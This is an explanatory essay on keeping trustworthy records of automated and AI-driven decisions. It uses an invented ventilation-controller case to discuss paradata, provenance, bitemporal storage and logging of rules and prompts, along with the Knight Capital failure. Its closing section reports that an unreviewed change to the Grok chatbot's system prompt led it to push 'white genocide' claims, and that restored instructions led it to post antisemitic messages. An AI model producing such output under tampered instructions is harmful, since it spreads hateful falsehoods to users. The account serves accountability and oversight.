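# Keeping records of AI models, automation and live data in operational systems

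## What a record of an automated decision must show

An operational record is information that an organisation keeps as evidence of its daily work, such as a signed delivery note, a case worker's file or the log of an ambulance control room. Organisations now leave many of the decisions behind such records to systems that combine live data, automated rules and AI models. These systems ventilate buildings, block suspicious card payments, send out repair crews and, in the case of AI agents, carry out whole tasks with software tools. Organisations usually keep the outcome because someone needs it, but they often don't keep the data the system received, its settings at the time, the exact model or a record of staff interventions. Without these, nobody can later establish why the system decided as it did.

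*AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) notes that archivists and AI specialists mean different things by "data". Archivists think in terms of records and regard data as the smallest meaningful units inside them, while AI specialists use the word for organised information of any size or form, factual or not. Luciana Duranti leads InterPARES, an international research project on trustworthy records. Much of the vocabulary below comes from its current phase, InterPARES Trust AI, which runs from 2021 to 2026 with 101 partner organisations in 42 countries.

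In an invented example, a controller manages ventilation in a university building. A sensor in each room measures carbon dioxide (CO2) in parts per million (ppm), which gives a rough idea of how stale the air is because people breathe the gas out. A model forecasts how many people will use the room. A rule opens the air damper, a motorised flap that lets in outside air, when CO2 reaches 1,000 ppm or the forecast reaches 50 people. At 08:00 on 3 March, the sensor in one room reads 780 ppm and the model forecasts 40 people. The damper stays shut, and the occupants complain.

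### What makes information a record

If the university kept one line about that morning, giving the room, the time and the word "shut", that line could well be a record. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard for records management, defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. This definition depends on purpose rather than form, so a collection of data qualifies as readily as a letter. The standard defines evidence as the documentation of a transaction, and a transaction as the smallest unit of a work process, an exchange between "two or more participants or systems", which need not involve a person. The message that carries 780 ppm from sensor to controller therefore fits this definition, and the university could hold evidence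 of it. If the next reading overwrites the figure, there is no record of the message, because nobody has maintained the information.

The standard also treats metadata, the data that describe a record's context, content and structure, as an essential part of every record. For example, a sensor reading of 780 can serve as evidence only if its metadata identify the room, the sensor, the unit of measurement and the minute it was taken.

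Archivists then ask whether a record deserves trust. Duranti names four qualities: reliability, accuracy, authenticity and usability. Authenticity here includes both a record's identity and its integrity. ISO's four qualities cover much the same things, but ISO lists integrity separately and treats accuracy as part of reliability.

An authentic record is what it purports to be, and its stated sender and time are correct. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's guidance on record-keeping systems, a record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and if anyone can see and trace any authorised additions. A reliable record represents the facts it records fully and accurately. A one-line log may be authentic and unaltered but still say too little about the decision to be a full record. Where machines take the measurements, accuracy should be considered separately, because a log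 can exactly reproduce an air sensor's reading even when that reading was wrong.

For a record to be usable, staff must be able to locate, retrieve and present it in reasonable time, with its links to related records in place. The US federal rules for government agencies, eCFR's *Electronic Records Management*, add that someone must be able to interpret it. They also require agencies to preserve context, through cross-references to related records, and structure, including the relationships between data elements. A university need not follow these rules, but the ventilation log could easily fall short of them by storing a reading, a threshold and a damper position with nothing to show that they belong to the same decision.

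Under ISO's standard, people with direct knowledge of the facts, or the systems that routinely conduct the transaction, should create records at the time of the event or soon afterwards. A memorandum written in September about the morning of 3 March is weak evidence of what happened that morning, though it is good evidence of what the university believed in September.

Older archival theory assumed that such records would arise by themselves. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson held that archives deserve trust because their makers had no thought of later readers, a quality he called impartiality. Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023), in *Positioning paradata*, argue that opaque AI tools upset the expectation that records will arise by themselves. Such a tool does not necessarily leave an adequate account of how it worked, so someone must decide beforehand what to capture. But an organisation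 that deliberately documents its own conduct has later readers in mind, and Cameron and colleagues leave open what impartiality could then mean. Automatic capture partly addresses this problem, because staff choose which fields the system will store before they know which decision anyone will dispute.

### The control loop

To choose those fields, staff need to know where in the system each step happens. Duranti describes systems of this kind as a continuous cycle. Sensors measure the real world and send their measurements to a controller, which determines a response, possibly using AI. Actuators carry out the response, and the sensors then measure its consequences, which become the input to the next round.

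In the ventilation system, the CO2 sensor takes a reading, the controller combines it with the forecast and applies the rule, and the motor adjusts the damper. The next CO2 reading shows the effect. InterPARES researchers have found similar systems in the building controls of Carleton University in Canada. Sensors and actuators do not have to be physical. In a fraud check, the stream of card payments serves as the sensor, and the software that declines a payment is the actuator.

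Duranti distinguishes systems by how much they involve people. Autonomous systems act without human involvement, others make recommendations, and in a third group people and AI share the power to act. When they share it, both can decide and act independently, one can correct or override the other, and control can pass between them. A log of the machine's commands then covers only part of what happened.

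The loop also relies on the same sensor to supply the input for a decision and to measure its effect. If the sensor reads too low, the controller leaves the damper shut, and later readings, also too low, seem to confirm that the room is fine. No other data in the loop would reveal the error. On 3 March the contrary evidence came from the occupants, whose complaints probably went to a help desk with no connection to the ventilation log. A record of the decision that keeps only the loop's data would omit those complaints.

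### Provenance and paradata

The provenance of a piece of information is its documented origin and what people or systems have since done to it. For the reading of 780 ppm, provenance would include the sensor, the time of measurement and every later change to the stored figure. An inquiry into a decision also needs an account of the process. Archivists call this paradata, a borrowed term for information about the procedures, tools and people that produced or processed a record.

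The term comes from survey research. In the late 1990s the sociologist Mick Couper saw that computerised questionnaires captured keystrokes, cursor movements and scrolling along with the answers, and that researchers could use these data to evaluate the questionnaire. Makers of digital reconstructions of historical sites later adopted the word for notes on their interpretive choices, as Cameron and colleagues recount.

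InterPARES Trust AI brought the term "paradata" into archives. *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability*, by Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, proposed that it should mean information about the "procedure(s) and tools used to create and process information resources" and about the people who carry out the procedures. The project's fuller working definition, which Duranti presented in 2025, adds information about the people who use the tools and about "the operation of the tools and the execution of the procedures". This last addition changes what an organisation has to keep. Under the shorter definition, the university could argue that a good manual for the controller was enough, but the fuller one also covers how the controller ran on 3 March.

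*Archivist in the machine* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and Franks, 2023) points out that the term is not limited to AI. It can therefore cover the rule that kept the damper shut, which compares two numbers with two limits and contains no AI.

Scholars disagree about where metadata ends and paradata begins. Duranti distinguishes them by purpose, with metadata helping people to search for, display and analyse a record, and paradata documenting the methods, processes and persons behind its production. Mark Mudge, who works on digital heritage, has dismissed the contrast as a "distinction without a difference", although he wants the same documentation and would call it provenance. Cameron and colleagues accept much of his argument. They say that records professionals define metadata as any data about data, which includes paradata, and they agree with the information scientist Isto Huvila that one item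 can be metadata, paradata or provenance depending on the question being asked. For example, the time stamp 08:00 helps a clerk to find the log entry and also fixes the decision's place in a sequence of events. *The Concept of Paradata* (2025) also treats the three as related.

The same information can therefore fall under more than one label. The term is still useful for testing whether a set of records explains a decision. With excellent metadata, an investigator may find the entry for 3 March in seconds and learn nothing about how the decision was made.

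Explainable AI is a separate but related field of research that tries to show why a tool produced a given output from given inputs. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow step by step. For the rest, researchers often build a simpler model that approximates the original, or vary the inputs and see which changes alter the result. These methods might show that the ventilation model's forecast of 40 people depended mainly on the timetable, but they could not show who set the limit at 50, whether that limit applied on the day, or whether a caretaker had switched the damper to manual. Cameron and colleagues describe explainability as a property of an AI system, and paradata as a property of records that comes from the documentation around them. An explanation can become paradata if someone keeps it, but it is still a reconstruction, and one that comes from an approximating model carries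 that model's errors.

### General and operational paradata

Duranti, drawing on the work of InterPARES colleagues, divides paradata into two kinds. General paradata documents a system as a whole, apart from any particular use. It includes preserved versions of the system, architecture diagrams, training and test data with their results, maintenance and upgrade documents, and the means of running the system again. Acceptance tests, internal audits and change-control papers are also general paradata. For the ventilation controller, general paradata would include the text of the rule, the file that holds the model, and the approval for any new threshold.

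Operational paradata documents a system in use: its inputs, control steps, actions and their effects. Here the categories follow the loop.

| Part of the loop | What Duranti lists | In the ventilation example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Logs of sensor data; camera footage where the system uses computer vision | The reading of 780 ppm, with its sensor and time |
| Controller | Control directions, relevant settings, intermediate data leading up to the decision, later AI explanations, warnings and notices that control is passing to a person | The forecast of 40 people; the limits of 1,000 ppm and 50 people |
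| Actuators | Control actions by people and by the system; messages from the system to its human controller and to outside parties | The damper's position and any manual override |
| Effects | Sensor data and camera footage | The CO2 readings after 08:00 |

The limit of 1,000 ppm is general paradata because it is part of the rule, and operational paradata because it was a setting in force at 08:00. It is recorded as both because a change to the limit may reach a particular room's controller late, or never. Change-control papers can show that the limit changed and who approved it, but only a trace from the controller shows which value it applied.

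Organisations that meet a documentation duty may still lack the records to explain a past automated decision. The US federal rules require agencies to maintain "up-to-date documentation" of their electronic information systems, adequate to identify all inputs and outputs and to describe the rules for adding, changing or deleting information. That is a sound requirement for running a system, but current documentation may not describe the system as it was when a decision was made. To explain in September a decision made in March, the university needs the March description, which it has since replaced.

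Records also tend to omit human factors. In *Documenting AI Use in Humanities Research*, Huvila finds that existing frameworks for documenting AI often stress technical matters and overlook human and contextual ones. Huvila writes about scholarship, but the same imbalance in a building's records would produce a thorough file on the forecasting model and nothing about the caretaker. Formal guidance for records managers is still at an early stage. ISO added a specification on records in AI-enabled organisations, *Information and documentation* (2026), to its work programme only on 31 March 2026.

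A record needs more than the items on both lists. According to Duranti, the crucial information lies less in individual data points than in the relations between them, so the documentation must connect what the system sensed, the logic it applied and the action that followed, and show when each step happened. The rest of the ventilation case shows how easily those connections are lost.

### The puzzle of the shut damper

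At 11:00 on 3 March, three hours after the decision, staff discover that the CO2 sensor reads 250 ppm low. They correct the stored value for 08:00 from 780 to 1,030 ppm. On 14 April they cut the CO2 threshold from 1,000 to 900 ppm. On 20 May a new model replaces the old one. Given the same inputs as on the morning of 3 March, it forecasts 55 people, while the old model forecast 40. Each of these changes is routine maintenance and may well improve the system. In September the university opens an inquiry into the complaints.

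| | At 08:00 on 3 March | As the system stands in September |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 value for 08:00 | 780 ppm | 1,030 ppm |
| CO2 threshold | 1,000 ppm | 900 ppm |
| Forecast from the same inputs | 40 people | 55 people |
| Threshold for people | 50 | 50 |
| Damper | Shut | Logged as shut |

To an investigator who has only the right-hand column, the controller appears not to have followed its own rule. The stored CO2 value is above the threshold and the forecast is above the limit for people. Either one should have opened the damper, but the log records it as shut. The investigator could spend weeks looking for a motor fault, a manual override or a software error, any of which would explain the record.

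The inquiry must also determine whether the controller followed its rule and whether the room should have had fresh air, two questions that are easy to confuse. The corrected figure of 1,030 ppm is relevant to the second. To answer the first, the investigator needs the data the controller had at 08:00, and the correction may have erased the only copy.

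## What the live data showed at the time of the decision

On the morning of 3 March, the sensor measured 780 ppm and a gateway passed the reading to a message queue. The controller collected it from there, and a database stored it for the facilities staff. By September, the reading may be gone from all of them. Each component discards data, mostly for sound reasons, because its designers meant it to run a building and nobody asked them to make it keep a history.

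### Where readings disappear

Data is first lost in the controller, which typically holds one value per sensor and overwrites it every ten seconds, because ventilating a room requires only the latest reading. Many sensors also reduce network traffic by transmitting only when the level has changed by more than a set amount. If that amount is 25 ppm, a stored value of 780 ppm can represent any level between 755 and 805 ppm, and an hour without messages can mean either that the level was steady or that the sensor had failed.

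A message queue, software that holds messages until other programs collect them, keeps more history than the controller, but not for long. Apache Kafka, one of the most widely used, deletes messages after about seven days by default. Some operators configure it to keep only the newest message from each sensor, so it loses earlier readings much as the controller does.

Networks also deliver readings late, which can change the averages a program calculates. *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams* (Ramaki and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that averages the temperatures from two weather stations every five minutes. It groups readings by when it processes them, not by when they were measured. On the first run, it puts three readings into each of two groups and gets averages of 21.0 and 22.0 °C. When an auditor runs the same data through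 the same code again, a network delay pushes one reading into the second group, and the averages change.

A late reading could decide whether a damper opens. Suppose a room's controller averages three readings of 980, 1,000 and 1,050 ppm. The mean is 1,010 ppm, which is high enough to open the damper. If the third reading arrives after the controller has stopped collecting readings for that average, the mean is 990 ppm and the damper stays shut.

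Ramaki and Schintke's remedy is to group readings by the time of measurement, in windows with fixed boundaries. A reading taken at time *t* belongs to window number ⌊*t*/Δ⌋, where Δ is the window's length and the brackets mean rounding down, so a network delay can't move it to another window. When a window closes, the program removes duplicates, writes each reading in a standard form and computes its hash, a short code that changes if the reading changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and stores that hash and the number of readings on a blockchain. The readings stay in ordinary files, from which an auditor can recompute the final hash and compare it with the stored one. Two computers produced identical results, but both were Macs running the same version of Java, so this was not a demanding test.

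This remedy can't explain a past decision, because its window includes the late reading, which the controller didn't have when it acted. A rerun would reliably produce 1,010 and an open damper, but the real damper stayed shut at 990. To explain that, the university needs a list of the readings that were in the group when the controller used it. The hash can protect this list from later tampering, but it can't establish that the readings were right.

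Large buildings and factories often keep long-term measurements in a database called a historian, which saves space by permanently discarding some detail (lossy compression). In a common method, swinging-door compression, the historian drops a reading if a straight line between the readings it keeps passes within a set tolerance of it. A later query for a dropped reading returns a point on that line. With a tolerance of 20 ppm, the historian might keep 960 ppm at 07:50 and 1,020 ppm at 08:10, and return 990 ppm for 08:00 although the sensor measured 1,005. Nobody would notice the difference on a graph of the day, but it changes the outcome under the rule in force in March, which opens the damper at 1,005 ppm but not at 990.

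Summaries lose more detail. Duranti reports that at Carleton University, the building's management platform sends facilities staff monthly reports on its operations, while an outside analytics service works on the real-time data. A monthly report is easy to file but unlikely to contain one room's reading at 08:00.

Finally, earlier data can be lost when people improve it. *Precisely and Persistently Identifying and Citing Arbitrary Subsets of Dynamic Data* (Rauber, Gößwein and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at the Forest Ecosystem Monitoring Cooperative, a research network in Vermont. The cooperative based its monitoring reports on a snapshot of the previous year's data, but its website held only one version, so later updates broke the links between its publications and the data behind them. Other contributors had avoided overwriting data by uploading every revision as a new data set,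 but users then couldn't tell which one to use.

### Units, calibration and location

Even if the reading of 780 survives, it still needs a unit, a sensor, a place and some account of how well the sensor was working. Building staff often rely for this on the sensor's point name, a string of abbreviations for the building, floor, equipment and measured quantity. Elias, Hutchins and Issa (2026) note in *Operational Digital Twins in the Built Environment* that the structure and meaning of these names vary between sites and suppliers, and that interpreting them often takes informal knowledge held by the staff. When those people leave, the database may be left with names that nobody can interpret.

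Elias and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of digital twins, which are virtual models that receive a building's data and support its operation. Only about half documented a formal, machine-readable description of what the data points were and how they related to each other. Fewer than a third used such descriptions to shape analysis or decisions more directly. Researchers chose to write up these projects, so documentation in ordinary buildings is presumably worse.

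Sensor locations change too. If staff swap two rooms' sensors during the summer, a search in September for March readings from "the sensor in this room" returns the other room's readings. The link between a sensor and a room therefore needs a start date and an end date. Elias and colleagues include this period of validity among the details that a building description can attach to each relationship, along with the source of the claim and its reliability. Carleton's platform stores each sensor's location, but if staff simply update that field, it would fail in the same way as the CO2 table.

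Calibration, the comparison of a sensor with a known reference, raises a harder problem because the correction staff made at 11:00 assumes that the sensor's error was the same three hours earlier. That may be false if the sensor was drifting, so the figure of 1,030 ppm is an estimate, though probably a good one. Anyone who relies on it in September should be able to see which reference staff used, when they tested the sensor and how far back they applied the correction.

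### Event time and recording time

Most of these problems become manageable if the database stores two times with each value. Event time is when the sensor took the reading, and recording time is when the system stored it. For most readings, the two differ by a second or less. A late reading has a gap of minutes or hours, and a correction has an old event time and a new recording time.

A table that keeps both is called bitemporal. Staff who correct a value in such a table don't overwrite anything. The database marks the old row as superseded and adds a new one:

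| CO2 | Event time | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 ppm | 3 March, 08:00 | 3 March, 08:00 | 3 March, 11:00 |
| 1,030 ppm | 3 March, 08:00 | 3 March, 11:00 | Still current |

The investigator can now query the 08:00 CO2 level either as the database stood at 08:00 or as it stands now. The first query selects the row whose recording period includes 08:00 and returns 780 ppm. The second returns 1,030 ppm. The controller followed its CO2 rule when it kept the damper shut, because 780 ppm was below the limit of 1,000, but by the best later estimate the room needed air.

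An investigator can also query later recording times. The database still held 780 at 10:59, but at 11:00 it held 1,030. From then on the university had information that the room had been stuffy, which may matter if investigators ask why nobody responded to the complaints that afternoon.

Rauber and colleagues compare three ways of storing the old versions. The first adds the time columns to the working table, which needs little extra space but forces programmers to change every program that uses the table. The second copies each new row at once into a separate history table, so existing programs need no changes, but current data is stored twice. The third, a hybrid, copies a row into the history table only when someone changes or deletes it. This saves space, but a query about the past has to search both tables, which is slower. The slower searches matter little to a university that holds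 an inquiry once or twice a year.

The standard for SQL, the common language of databases, has covered tables of this kind since 2011, but support in products is patchy. On 15 September 2026, the developers of PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, withdrew from version 19 a command for changing a value over only part of its event-time period.

Bitemporal storage preserves what the database held, which may not match what the controller used, because the controller may have read the queue a moment before the database did. Tests of *HyProv* (2025), a system that tracks the provenance of scientific workflows, suggest this delay can be very short. With 250 events, half appeared in the provenance record within about 2 milliseconds of happening, and the slowest took about 5. In the largest workflows, 95 per cent appeared in under a quarter of a second. Those events came from software in a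 computing cluster, though, and readings from a battery-powered sensor on a poor radio link could take far longer. If a decision depends on a reading that arrived within the same second, only the controller's own log can show which value it used.

### Citing data that changes

Scientists have a similar problem when they publish a result from a database that keeps changing. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes the sharing of research data, first published a method for this in 2015. Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, revised it. In outline it works as follows:

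1. The database keeps every version of a value, with the time at which that version became visible in the system.
2. When someone selects data worth citing, the system stores the query and the time it ran, and gives the pair a permanent identifier.
3. The system puts the result in a fixed order and computes a checksum, a short code that depends on the whole result.
4. To retrieve the data later, the system runs the stored query against the data as they stood at the stored time, and checks the result against the checksum.

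For the ventilation system, the stored query would be the controller's request for the room's latest CO2 reading, and the stored time would be 08:00 on 3 March. Rerunning the query in September for that time returns 780 ppm, and the matching checksum confirms that the result has not changed. Running it against the current data returns 1,030 ppm, and the system may also list the differences between the two.

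Step 3 fixes the row order because the same rows in a different order produce a different checksum, and because some later calculations depend on the order. Queries should avoid functions such as averages, whose last digits can vary between database systems. The stored query should instead fetch the individual readings and leave the averaging to a later, separately documented step. Rauber and Parsons also advise against identifying data by major and minor version numbers, as programmers do with software, because nobody can know in advance which corrections are minor.

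The method doesn't require a database to keep everything. For data that change very fast, Rauber and Parsons accept overwriting a value if no one could have read it before it was replaced, which makes sense because a value no program has read can't have influenced a decision. They also allow deletion under a suitable policy. The checksum will then show that the result has changed, but it can't be used to recover the data.

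For operational records, their most debatable rule is that an organisation must not store exported copies of the data instead of using this method. They argue that copies waste space, are cumbersome to manage, and are acceptable only as an extra precaution. This argument is convincing for a climate archive whose users select overlapping sets of files of up to 16 gigabytes each. It is much weaker for a ventilation decision that used 200 small numbers, because a copy would take about 3 kilobytes, hardly more than the query and its description. A stored query also becomes useless if the database is switched off, which can happen when a building changes suppliers. The method requires the organisation to migrate its stored queries along with the data and verify the result, but a facilities department may not have anyone to do this. For evidence of individual decisions, keeping both the query and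 the copy seems safer.

Adopters' experience suggests that the order of work matters. The Earth Observation Data Centre in Vienna needed roughly one person-month because its storage already kept versions and timestamps. The Vermont cooperative spent several person-months, mostly on reorganising its data so that it could keep versions, and less than one on the store of queries. VAMDC, an international network of databases on atoms and molecules, estimated its effort at about 20 person-months. All three manage scientific data and none controls equipment, so these figures are only a rough guide for a building operator.

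VAMDC chose to keep sending users their data when its query store is unreachable, even though those queries go unrecorded. A ventilation controller should likewise keep running when its logging server is down, so that air quality doesn't suffer. It should also record when logging stopped and resumed, or an investigator may take the gap to mean that the controller made no decisions.

### Training models on corrected data

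Corrected data can also mislead a model. To train one, engineers pair past inputs with what happened next. Suppose the university's next occupancy model takes the CO2 level as an input, and engineers build its training examples from the current, corrected table. The model learns that just over 1,000 ppm at eight o'clock goes with a full room. In service, another sensor that reads low gives 780 ppm for an equally full room, so the model forecasts too few people. If tests before launch use the same corrected table, the model will score well in them and then do worse in the building.

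In fraud checks, late information can cause bigger errors. The number of disputed payments on a card is a useful warning sign, but customers often dispute a payment weeks after making it. If engineers take the count from today's table, the count attached to a March payment includes disputes filed in April. The model then trains on information it won't have when it must approve or decline a payment.

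A point-in-time join prevents both errors. A join combines rows from different tables, and a point-in-time join uses the time of each past decision as a cut-off. For the decision at 08:00 on 3 March, it keeps only readings with an event time of 08:00 or earlier, drops any version that the system recorded after 08:00, and selects the latest remaining reading. It must check both the event time and the recording time, because the correction has an event time of 08:00 and a join that checked event time alone would still select 1,030.

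The cut-off applies only to the inputs. The outcome the model learns to predict, in this case how many people actually came, should be as accurate as possible, so engineers should take it from the corrected data.

Engineers may also have reason to train on corrected inputs. A model trained on the faulty sensor's readings learns to associate 780 ppm with air that was really at about 1,030 ppm. Once staff have repaired the sensor, the corrected history may resemble the model's future inputs more closely than the original readings do. The engineers have to judge whether the fault is over or typical of the sensors the model will depend on, and they can choose between the two versions only if the database has kept both.

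### Keeping every reading or only the ones used

The simplest strategy is to keep everything. Suppose the university has 5,000 sensors that each report every 10 seconds, and that a reading takes 16 bytes, 8 for the time and 8 for the value. The alternative is to keep only the values that the system used. If it makes 500 decisions a day and each uses 200 values, the comparison looks like this:

| | Every reading | Only values used in decisions |
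|---|---|---|
| Values per day | 5,000 × 8,640 = 43.2 million | 500 × 200 = 100,000 |
| Storage per day, at 16 bytes each | 691 MB | 1.6 MB |
| Storage per year | 252 GB | 0.58 GB |

The second strategy takes 1/432 of the space. Both figures are underestimates, because 16 bytes leave no room for a sensor's identity or a recording time. Adding an 8-byte recording time raises the first strategy's figure to about 1 GB a day, before any indexes or backups. Even so, a year of complete readings from this campus would fit on an ordinary laptop.

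Keeping the values used has an advantage besides size. The copy contains the 780 ppm reading that the controller used, and later corrections to the main database don't change it. This makes the copy better evidence than the full archive for checking whether the controller followed its rule.

It is much worse evidence of whether the rule or the sensor worked well. Outdoor air contains roughly 430 ppm of CO2, and an empty room drifts towards that level overnight. A sensor that reads 250 ppm low would have reported about 180 ppm in the early hours of 3 March, which is impossible in a normal building and would have exposed the fault. If no decision used that reading, the second strategy discards it. It also discards the readings after 08:00 unless a later decision used them, so nobody can see how stale the room became. If a software error had caused the controller to skip a room, there would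 have been no decisions about that room and so no data from it. Engineers who wanted to test a different rule on past data would have only the inputs that the old rule had selected.

Duranti recommends a mix of continuous, sampled and event-based recording, with trigger points defined beforehand. The university could keep the values used in every decision and one reading per sensor every 15 minutes. The samples would add 7.7 MB a day, or 2.8 GB a year, and would have included the impossible value at night. The university could also keep all readings for 30 days, which takes about 21 GB at a time, and copy those from the hours around a complaint or manual override before they expire. This works only if complaints reach the people who run the archive within the 30 days. Privacy rules must also allow it, because CO2 readings from a one-person office reveal when its occupant was in.

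### Measured costs of tracing results to readings

Storing readings takes fewer resources than recording which of them contributed to which result. *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* (Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a system handling a million events per second would create 3.6 billion provenance entries an hour at the point of entry alone. The university's sensors produce 500 readings per second, or 1.8 million an hour, so a campus may be able to keep provenance records that a large payment network could not.

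Moravskyi and Levus (2026), in *Development of an adaptive data provenance control method*, used a single workstation to measure how much processing provenance recording requires. They simulated 5,000 sensors sending about 15,000 readings per second in total, 30 times the university's rate, and a program checked the readings for anomalies in one-minute groups. In one set of runs, the program recorded no provenance. In another, it recorded every reading behind every result, using techniques from two earlier systems. One of these, GeneaLog (Palyvos-Giannas, Gulisano and Papatriantafilou, 2018), attaches a small, fixed amount of information to each reading so that analysts can trace results back without storing all the raw input. In the third set, an adaptive controller reduced the detail recorded whenever the processor or memory came under pressure. The table gives the average processor load.

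| Length of run | No provenance | Adaptive | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5.5% | 18.3% | 35.6% |
| 15 minutes | 4.8% | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| 30 minutes | 4.6% | 7.9% | 41.4% |

Full provenance took between 6.5 and 9 times as much processing as no provenance, but the program still kept up with the incoming data at about 14,700 readings per second. The exact ratios are uncertain because the three-minute runs with full provenance varied from 18 to 62 per cent, and each 30-minute average rests on only two runs. Moravskyi and Levus didn't measure how much storage the provenance needed or test late readings.

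The adaptive method appears to add little overhead over 30 minutes mainly because it spent more of that time recording little or nothing. Above 30 per cent processor load it keeps only a summary, such as the number of readings in a group, and above 40 per cent it keeps no provenance at all. Load tends to rise when something unusual is happening, so the gaps are likely to fall in the minutes that investigators would want to examine. An operator could instead keep full records of decisions with serious consequences and cut detail only from routine ones.

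Kosyfaki and colleagues propose another way to keep records smaller, but have not yet reported measurements. Their method counts how many items flow from one processing step to the next in each interval. In their example, three links with quantities of 450, 775 and 775 replace separate links for 2,000 items. These counts can show that a sensor has stopped sending readings or that one source has begun to dominate a result. They acknowledge that the method loses individual events and their order within an interval. For the five minutes before 08:00 on 3 March, such a record would show that the room's sensor sent 30 readings, but not their values.

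## The rules, settings and prompts that drive the automation

The reading of 780 ppm explains the shut damper only if the investigator also knows the limit that the controller compared it with. That limit is part of the automation logic, which consists of the rules, thresholds, code, schedules and prompts that turn data and model outputs into actions. Programmers usually keep code in a repository, which preserves each version of a file with its author and date, but the repository may not show the logic in force on 3 March. Staff change many settings outside it, a new version may reach only some of the machines, and code can depend on files that change when the code does not.

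### Where the logic is kept

Some of these places need a definition. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without new code. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives along with each user's message. In a university building, the logic could sit in at least seven places:

| Place | Example | How someone changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller code | The rule that either limit opens the damper | A contractor loads a new program |
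| Thresholds | 1,000 ppm and 50 people | An operator types a number on a control screen |
| Schedules | The hours when ventilation runs | A caretaker edits a calendar |
| Feature flags | A switch that turns the forecast on for some buildings | A developer clicks a button on a web page |
| Spreadsheets | A list of rooms with special limits | Someone overwrites a cell |
| Workflow tools | The steps that turn a complaint into a repair job | An office manager rearranges a diagram |
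| System prompts | Instructions to an AI assistant that answers complaints | A developer edits a block of text |

Often only the code is kept in a repository. Staff can change the rules, settings and prompts in other tools without waiting for a new release, and whether those tools keep the old values depends on the product and how it was set up. Public Record Office Victoria, the Australian state's archives authority, recommends that public offices using AI document the code, the environment it runs in and the intermediate logic, as well as the final decision.

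### The threshold in March

On 14 April an operator changed a setting from 1,000 to 900 on the control screen. If the control system stores only the current value, an investigator who checks in September will find 900 and no record of the earlier value.

Using the wrong threshold does not change the answer for the room in dispute, because the original reading of 780 ppm is below both limits and the corrected reading of 1,030 ppm is above both, but it does for other rooms. Suppose the room next door read 940 ppm that morning, with a forecast of 30 people. The controller was right to leave the damper shut under the limit of 1,000 ppm, but it seems to have failed when judged against a limit of 900 ppm. Every decision before 14 April with a reading from 900 to 999 ppm and a forecast below 50 would be misjudged in the same way. An investigator who checked the whole building might find dozens of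 these and conclude that the controllers were faulty. Occupants could also argue that the university broke its own limit of 900 ppm in March, although it had not yet adopted that limit.

The threshold stored in the repository may not be the one the controller used. Control systems often have a default for the whole site and let staff override it for one building or room. The repository might hold the default of 1,000 while this room's controller used 1,100 because someone had complained about draughts. The investigator needs the value that applied after any overrides.

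### Knight Capital's eighth server

Even when all the logic is code, a repository records what programmers wrote but not which machines were running it. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of this gap. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years.

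Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was full. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

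When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers started Power Peg too.

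Knight's repository could have held the correct code throughout, but nobody had a list of the version each server was running. Logging the flag would not have been enough either, because "yes" meant one thing on seven servers and another on the eighth. The one useful trace was a set of 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", which an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 that morning. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

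Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### The change to Grok's prompt

Changing a system prompt takes no programming, but it can alter a system's behaviour as much as new code. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers users on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. The change bypassed xAI's review process for prompts and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

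Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, video games and a television service (Newsday, 2025). It is less certain how long this lasted, because xAI's statement gives no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says it lasted a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. The start time is also uncertain by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May.

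xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change. It did not include the altered text or name the person responsible. The company may hold both, but outsiders have neither the instruction nor a full set of its effects. xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its system prompts in a public repository.

Within two months, a second incident exposed a weakness in the last of these measures. On 7 July, an update to other code brought retired instructions back into use. They influenced Grok for 16 hours, during which it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed three lines, including one telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison noted in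 *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Outsiders had been looking at the published prompts instead. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an instruction there not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Automatic publication would have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Most of xAI's public prompts are templates written in the Jinja language, which a program fills in before the model receives them. The finished text can therefore differ between two users on the same day.

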